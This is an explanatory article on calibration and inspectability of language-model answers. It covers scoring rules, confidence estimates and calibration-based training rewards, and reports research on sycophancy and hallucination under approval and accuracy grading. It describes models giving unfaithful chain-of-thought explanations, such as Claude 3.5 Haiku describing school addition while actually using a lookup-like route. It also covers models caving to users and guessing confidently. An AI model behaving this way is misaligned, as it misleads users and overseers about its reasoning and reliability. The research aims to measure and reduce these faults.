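# Calibrated and inspectable AI answers through explicit probabilistic and logical reasoning

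## What calibrated and inspectable answers are, and how they are measured

An AI answer is calibrated if the probability stated with it matches how often answers given that probability are right. It is inspectable if a reader can test whether the reasoning given for it supports the answer. Both properties matter most to people who must act on an answer they cannot easily check.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic system that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 70%. If the system is well calibrated, about 70% of the patients who receive that figure have the disease, and a doctor can weigh the number against the risks of treatment. The doctor may also want to know why the figure is 70%. A written explanation helps only if its steps are correct and it describes how the system actually reached the figure.

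### How a language model comes to give an answer

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of existing text.

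Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, which is not enough to make it a good assistant. Developers therefore continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Approval training rewards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Correctness-only training gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. It is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that this scheme rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and gives the same zero reward for declining to answer as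 for a mistake. Both kinds of training can distort the confidence a model expresses.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm: the squares of the legs add up to 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. Writing out the steps often makes the answer more accurate, but that doesn't show that the steps explain the answer.

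### Ten answers, scored four ways

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and writes a confidence of 0.8 beside every answer. Let $q_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition

$$P(a = 1 \mid q = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

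Here the condition fails, since answers at 0.8 are right only 60% of the time. With real data nobody can test it exactly, because confidence can take any value and few answers share precisely the same one. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into bins, say ten bins of width 0.1, and to compare average confidence with accuracy inside each. A plot of that comparison is a reliability diagram, on which a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin $b$, is the expected calibration error:

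$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

In the example all ten answers fall into one bin, and the ECE is 0.2.

The Brier score does without bins. It takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau and is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - a_i)^2$$

Each of the six right answers has a squared error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and each of the four wrong ones $0.8^2 = 0.64$, which averages to 0.28. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a version that counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its values for such yes-or-no forecasts are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

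The logarithmic score charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be the case:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[a_i \ln q_i + (1-a_i)\ln(1-q_i)\bigr]$$

The logarithmic score is much harsher on confident mistakes than the Brier score. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score, and the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. Some authors reverse the signs and treat both scores as rewards to maximize. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats them as penalties, so lower is better.

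None of these measures directly shows how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.5, the value expected by chance, because every comparison is a tie.

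The same ten answers come out quite differently under other confidence figures:

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier | Log | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all ten | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on five (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 on the six right, 0.85 on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

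Anyone who knows a model's base rate, meaning its overall share of right answers, can get an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero by assigning that rate to every answer as its confidence. For example, a model that gets six of ten answers right is perfectly calibrated if it gives each one a confidence of 0.6, but a user still can't tell which four to reject. *JUCAL* (2026) calls this "absurd" because it makes calibration perfect and leaves accuracy unchanged, but removes all information about individual cases.

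In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe forecasts that repeat the historical average as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast's probabilities are. They endorse making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

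The Brier score measures both aims because it is the sum of two parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that strictly proper scores in general split this way. The first part is the squared calibration gap. The second, called refinement, is the uncertainty left within each group of answers that share a confidence level, which is $r(1-r)$ for a group with accuracy $r$. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.8 produces a score of $0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28$. Giving every answer 0.6 removes the 0.04 and leaves the 0.24. Splitting the answers into a stronger five and a weaker five lowers refinement to 0.20, the average of 0.16 and 0.24.

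The bottom row of the table shows the reverse fault. The confidence figures separate right from wrong answers perfectly, but four wrong answers have a confidence of 0.85. All of that Brier score is calibration error, which someone with past results could remove by relabelling 0.95 as 1 and 0.85 as 0, whereas no relabelling can help a model that gives every answer the same confidence. Real systems show milder forms of the bottom row's fault. Damani and colleagues calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities of its answer words on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. This method had the best AUROC of all those they compared (0.72), but its ECE was 0.36.

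Calibration also depends on the questions, so a calibration figure means little unless the test questions are reported with it. A model that Damani and colleagues trained to state its confidence had an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on, but an average ECE of 0.21 across six other datasets.

### Why the true probability gets the best score

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other number does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Let an answer have probability $p$ of being right, and let the stated confidence be $q$. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-q)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $q^2$. The expected penalty is

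$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; q^2 - 2pq + p \;=\; (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero at $q = p$ and positive everywhere else, so the expected penalty has its only minimum at the true probability. The logarithmic score's expected penalty also has its only minimum there, because its derivative, $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, is negative when $q < p$ and positive when $q > p$.

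A small change to a scoring rule can make it improper. If the penalty is the plain difference $|q-a|$ instead of the squared difference, then with $p = 0.6$ the expected penalty is 0.48 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery also discuss the zero-one score, which only checks whether the outcome given the highest probability occurred. It is proper but not strictly proper, because stating 0.6 and stating 0.99 get the same score, so a forecaster has no incentive to state the true probability. Under the Brier score, by contrast, a forecaster is, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself" if he states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

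An answer, once written, is either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues observe that the uncertainty belongs to a predictor with limited information or computing power. In practice, the "true probability" $p$ is how often answers reached with the same information and computing power are right.

ECE is not a proper score. In the table, a model whose answers divide into an 80% group and a 40% group has the same ECE if it gives 0.6 for every answer, but its Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.24. Binning can also hide miscalibration. If the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 holds ten answers at 0.62 that are all right and ten at 0.68 of which three are right, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the measured error is zero even though the model is badly miscalibrated. Chatterjee and Barber show that, for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, no estimation method can guarantee accuracy without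 assumptions about the data, however large the sample. Their substitute sorts answers by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbouring answers. Where the model is overconfident, neighbouring errors tend to share a sign, which makes their products positive.

Even so, papers report ECE more often than any other measure. A high ECE is a reliable sign of poor calibration, but a low ECE means little without a Brier score or an AUROC alongside it.

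### Where the confidence figure comes from

All these scores take the number $q$ as given. Three common ways to get it from a language model are to use word probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or stated confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier research along the same lines.

Word probabilities are already available because a language model computes them to generate text. Pretraining fits them with the logarithmic score, a strictly proper scoring rule, but applies that score to the next token. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each wording gets a moderate probability although the answer is the same. A model that has reached a wrong answer in its chain of thought will then write that answer with near certainty. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) attributes the unreliability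 of raw word probabilities to this mismatch between predicting text and judging whether a finished response is correct.

The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the prompt placed before the answer when measuring its probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average ECE stayed at about 0.31 because underconfidence had turned into overconfidence of similar size, while AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. ECE alone would not have shown the prompt's effect, and Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside it.

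Agreement among repeated answers needs no access to the model's internals. The user asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording of each reply, and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer. Bayes' rule describes what such agreement is worth. The rule turns a prior, the probability of a hypothesis $H$ before some evidence $E$, into a posterior, its probability afterwards:

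$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose an answer has a prior probability of 0.6 of being right, and a second attempt repeats it 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. If the second attempt agrees, the posterior is $0.54/(0.54+0.12)$, or about 0.82. If the model instead repeats wrong answers 90% of the time too, the posterior stays at 0.6. Agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the model repeats wrong answers less often than right ones, and the model will tend to repeat a misconception that is common in its training text.

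Stated confidence is the probability that a model, when asked, writes out with its answer. It is the easiest of the three to obtain and the only one that an ordinary reader sees. Without special training, it can be almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked only for a percentage, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. When Kim and Kang supplied the answer and had the model write only the probability, correct reference answers received on average just 0.056 more confidence than wrong answers taken from another model.

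A method can combine more than one of the three readings. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that averages the ten digits the model could write after "0.", weighted by their probabilities. Another takes the majority answer from several attempts and averages the confidence stated in the attempts that gave that answer. A description of "the model's confidence" is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how it was read.

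### Three senses of inspectable

Inspectability has no counterpart to the Brier score, partly because the word covers three things that are easy to confuse: whether a person can read the reasoning, whether a person or a program can check its steps, and whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it produced the answer.

A model asked for 36 + 59 might answer 95 and add that two middling numbers usually come to something in the nineties. Anyone can read that remark, but it contains no step to check, and the model may well have reached 95 another way. The answer might instead come with a derivation from the axioms of arithmetic, thousands of lines long and in formal symbols. A proof-checking program can verify the derivation, but hardly any human can follow it, and a developer could attach it to an answer that was produced another way. Or the model might write a string of private code words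 before answering. If scrambling the string ruins the answer, the string helped to produce it, but nobody can read or check the string.

In practice, the danger is that a model gives reasoning that is readable and correct but is not how it reached the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a real case involving this same sum. Researchers traced the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition features with something like a lookup table, which included an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup table.

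*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since readers are less likely to question it than one that looks wrong.

Barez and colleagues say that for an explanation to be faithful, each step should matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the conclusion. The conclusion should depend only on the stated steps, and the account should include every important cause, though not every internal computation. They add soundness, meaning that the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, but do not strictly require it, since a model can faithfully report mistaken reasoning. Their triangle example shows how a conclusion can fail to depend on the stated steps. When the false line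 "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" is added to the question, a model may go through the usual steps, answer 32, and never mention where the number came from. In the terms of *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), this is a shortcut, because information goes from the prompt to the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

Careful reading does not reliably show which reasoning steps affect the answer either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured a step's importance by restarting a model many times from just before and just after the step, and counting how often each set of runs reached the original final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences questioning whether it had made an error, first about the problem setup and later about a point's coordinates. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final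 answer, while the second, which exposed a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

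## How approval and right-or-wrong grading distort confidence

Approval training rewards answers that raters like, and raters tend to like agreement and confident wording. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't depend on what the user wants to hear, but it doesn't penalize a model for guessing.

### How a mild taste for agreement grows

In approval training, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties the rewards $r$ of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers the first:

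$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis of real preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. If raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 60% of the time, the formula gives the agreeing answer a reward about 0.41 higher.

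Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how such a gap affects the trained model. Training increases reward, while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. In the ideal result, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the push toward reward. Suppose a model at first agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers all carry 0.41 more reward than correcting ones. Each unit of $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The model agrees 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 76% of the time at $\beta = 5$, although raters never preferred agreeing answers more than 60% of the time.

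Real rewards vary from answer to answer. What matters then is whether agreement and high reward go together among the starting model's own answers. With $A = 1$ for an agreeing answer and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}.$$

The change is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement. If a model almost never endorses a particular false belief, training amplifies that belief little, so the damage is mainly on questions where the model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and that behavior drifted in every configuration they tried.

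The formula holds for any feature of an answer, including confident wording. Leng and colleagues reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025) that reward models favor confident answers, a preference that training would amplify. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, without measuring the effect, that rewarding length and confidence over accuracy pushes models toward detailed fabrication.

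### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*) that confident falsehoods originate in pretraining and persist because models are graded on accuracy. Some facts, such as a private person's birthday, follow no pattern. A model that has never seen the birthday can only spread its probability over the calendar. That distribution may be perfectly calibrated, but the model has to write one date to finish the sentence, and that date is almost certainly wrong. For a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

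Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward that answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may rate that response below an answer with factual errors.

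Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the one that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

The proof identifies the best strategy under the grade, but it doesn't show that any particular model learned to guess because of that grade. Kalai and colleagues argue that the pressure to guess comes from developers choosing data, algorithms and finished models by their benchmark scores. Correctness-only training applies that pressure more directly, because the grade is itself the reward.

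Their remedy is to state the cost of an error in the question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score of answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. (The preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

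| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams use them or once did. The new part is telling the model about the penalties, since it cannot adjust to them otherwise. When GPT-5-mini was told that only right answers counted, its abstentions fell to 1.5% of questions and its accuracy was 21.8%, higher than o4-mini's 20.2%.

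Kalai and colleagues also tested whether stating the stakes in the question would make developers more willing to adopt a safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the question gave no grading rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who wanted a high leaderboard score would leave the safeguard out. When the question stated a threshold of 0.5, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

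A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below $t$. Someone who needs the confidence value itself has to score that value, as Damani and colleagues' reward does.

### How overconfident trained models are

The classic evidence that later training harms calibration comes from histograms in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D matched its accuracy well, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one model's word probabilities and cannot separate the effect of approval from the effect of grading.

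Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found a similar pattern in five families of small open models. They measured the gap in log-probability between a model's top two answers. Post-training multiplied that gap by two to twenty, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of four question sets and by up to 17 on the fourth. The released models typically gave their top answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy.

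Larger commercial models are overconfident too. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have beaten them. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the penalty stated in the question made abstaining the better choice whenever the model was less than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues also note that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, when no reported accuracy had reached 30%. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the website Live in the Future reports 57% accuracy and an 86% "hallucination rate" on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Since these add up to more than 100%, the second figure probably means that GPT-5.5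 gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on 86% of the questions it didn't get right.

### The stage at which sycophancy appears

If raters' preferences cause sycophancy, sycophancy should rise when preference training begins. Testing this requires models whose developers published a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers to instructions, comes between pretraining and preference training.

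Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on the checkpoints of three open models. The rebuttal test counts how often a model drops a correct mathematical or medical answer when the user objects. The opinion test counts how often it sides with views the user has just expressed, given two options. The advice test has another model judge whether replies to personal questions flatter the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

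| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
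| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Before preference training, the fine-tuned checkpoints already had at least 92% of the score they had after it. Yang and colleagues then looked for an internal direction, a pattern of activity that separates sycophantic from other answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In every family, the four datasets that activated it most came from fine-tuning, which also supplied 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. They conclude that preferences are probably not the primary cause.

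The table better supports a weaker conclusion. A model with no leaning toward the user would score 50 on the opinion test, so the 92% figure and others like it count neutral behavior as sycophancy. Fine-tuned OLMo 3 had 85% of the released model's raw score but about 68% of its excess over 50. SmolLM3 scored 91.8 before preference training, so it had little room to rise. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data activated the sycophantic direction more than the rejected ones, as the standard account predicts. Much of the fine-tuning data came from commercial models that had gone through preference training, so the fine-tuned models may have picked up raters' tastes by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Neither account explains the largest late jump in the table, the 11.7 points that OLMo 3 gained on the opinion test during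 a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Part of the dispute disappears once we separate two kinds of sycophancy, deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving in to a later objection. Yao and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions, sometimes placing a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and sometimes objecting after the model had answered. Every pretrained model already shifted toward claims in the prompt, and it shifted more when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training widened the differences between sources but mostly kept their order.

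When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. The tendency to give in was present after fine-tuning, and preference training then weakened it in Tülu 3 and strengthened it in OLMo 2.

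In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a reason to treat agreeing with a stated opinion and giving in to a bare "Are you sure?" as separate behaviors. They found that in three open models, a stated opinion acted through a set of early attention heads, the components that move information between words. Switching off these heads removed much of the agreement and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. "Are you sure?" acted through different heads, which suppressed the original answer.

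Sycophancy can rise before fine-tuning. In the widest survey, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. They showed each model a short moral account, wrote its first verdict for it ("wrong" or "acceptable"), and had the user disagree. They measured how often the model changed its verdict, minus how often it did so after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, this excess rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when instruction-like text entered the training data, well before fine-tuning. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until fine-tuning, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. Between the pretrained and released models, it typically changed by 11 points, rising in some lines and falling in others.

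So some pretrained models give in to an objection, contrary to what Yao and colleagues saw. The planted verdicts may account for part of the difference, since a model may be less likely to stick to a verdict it would never have given. Huang and Cai also found that later training largely determines which questions a model gives in on. For Tülu 3 70B, the checkpoint after preference training identified the released model's most pressure-sensitive questions with 90% precision, compared with 50% for a model trained differently from the same base.

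Sycophancy can thus arise without preference training, which in these open models strengthens or weakens an existing tendency. The covariance formula is consistent with both effects, because its sign depends on the reward. The standard account may still hold for large commercial models, whose intermediate checkpoints are not public. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI, which attributed one regression to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. But removing approval from training, as the Scientist AI proposal would, does not by itself remove deference learned from ordinary text.

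### When moving toward the user is reasonable

A user's opinion is often evidence, so a model should take it into account. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 70% and B, C and D 10% each, and the user says the answer is B. If such users name the right option half the time and spread their errors evenly, Bayes' rule raises B to 25% and lowers A to 58%. The model should become less confident but still answer A. If such users are right 95% of the time, B rises to 86% and the model should switch to B. If users ask "Are you sure?" equally often after right and wrong answers, the question is not evidence and should not change the model's probabilities.

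Under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence shifts the log-odds between two answers by the same amount however firmly the model held the first one. Firmly held answers should therefore survive evidence that overturns weakly held ones. Models roughly followed this pattern when Yao and colleagues placed a claim before the question. The shift varied by at most a factor of two or three, and models changed firm answers far less often. When the same claim came as a reply, the released versions of OLMo 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of their firmest answers too. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, and it is hard to describe as weighing evidence. Qwen2.5 was the exception, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

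Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tested models for sycophancy on questions with no agreed answer, such as moral judgments. They ask a model for its prior probability that a statement is true, and for the probability of some evidence if the statement is true and if it is false, then calculate the posterior that these numbers imply. They compare this with the posterior the model states when nobody has given an opinion, when a third party has, and when the user has. They count it as sycophancy if the model's posterior moves more for the user's opinion than for the third party's. They found sycophancy across several models. It did the most harm in models that already over-reacted to evidence, while in a model that under-reacts it can accidentally bring the stated posterior closer to the Bayesian one. The test checks whether a model's probabilities are coherent, so a model with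 badly mistaken estimates of the evidence can still pass.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, treat sycophancy on factual questions as ordinary updating with too much weight on the user. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions that the models could answer, and added a claim that a wrong option was correct. The models followed experts and lookup tools more often than users, and followed sources more often when their stated accuracy was higher. But they gave a user's unsupported claim more weight than a neutral third party's. Telling a model that only a factual grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that it wasn't adjusting its answer to please whoever would see it, though approval training could still have caused the behavior.

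This makes it hard to remove sycophancy without also making models less receptive to reliable sources. On a mix of questions where the user's suggestion was sometimes right, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. But Opus 5 also accepted the same suggestions from a trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that warned against sycophancy made models less likely to accept suggestions from either users or trustworthy sources. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in two small open models with billions of weights, the models also became worse at accepting correct information from reliable sources.

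An agreeable model can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a person who shares a hypothesis with a chatbot and receives examples chosen to fit it. The person assumes the examples are a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule. If each example seems three times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, three examples raise the person's confidence from 50% to 96%, even though the chatbot would have supplied the same examples if the hypothesis were false.

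## Rewarding a model for stating its true confidence

Training that rewards only correctness gives a confident mistake the same reward as a hesitant one. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence to the usual reward of 1 or 0. Most later methods build on RLCR or use it as a baseline.

### How RLCR works

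For each question the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets $a$ to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.64. At full confidence the rewards are 1 and −1, and at zero confidence both are 0. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and the training algorithm makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely.

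Combining two goals in one reward carries a risk. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, is perfectly calibrated, so a model might earn more by failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR does not have this flaw. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected Brier penalty is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which leaves an expected reward of

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

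For any answer, the average reward is highest when the model states confidence $q = p$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right. An honest model then earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberate error earns 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of being right. The theorem shows which behavior earns the most reward, but only an experiment can show how closely a trained model follows it.

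### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. The facts needed to answer each question are in two particular paragraphs. The researchers removed both from a third of the questions, one from another third, and neither from the rest, so the model often had to answer without all the facts it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six question sets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

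| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

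The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the question and the finished response and estimates the chance that the answer is right.

After correctness-only training, the model was nearly certain of almost everything. It got 37% of the HotpotQA answers wrong, and its ECE was also 0.37. RLCR cut the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points.

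On unfamiliar questions, RLCR more than halved the ECE, from 0.46 to 0.21. That is still a large error, so a reader can't assume that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The 0.21 is an average, and the error varied widely by dataset, from 0.06 on the trivia set TriviaQA to 0.30 on CommonsenseQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA.

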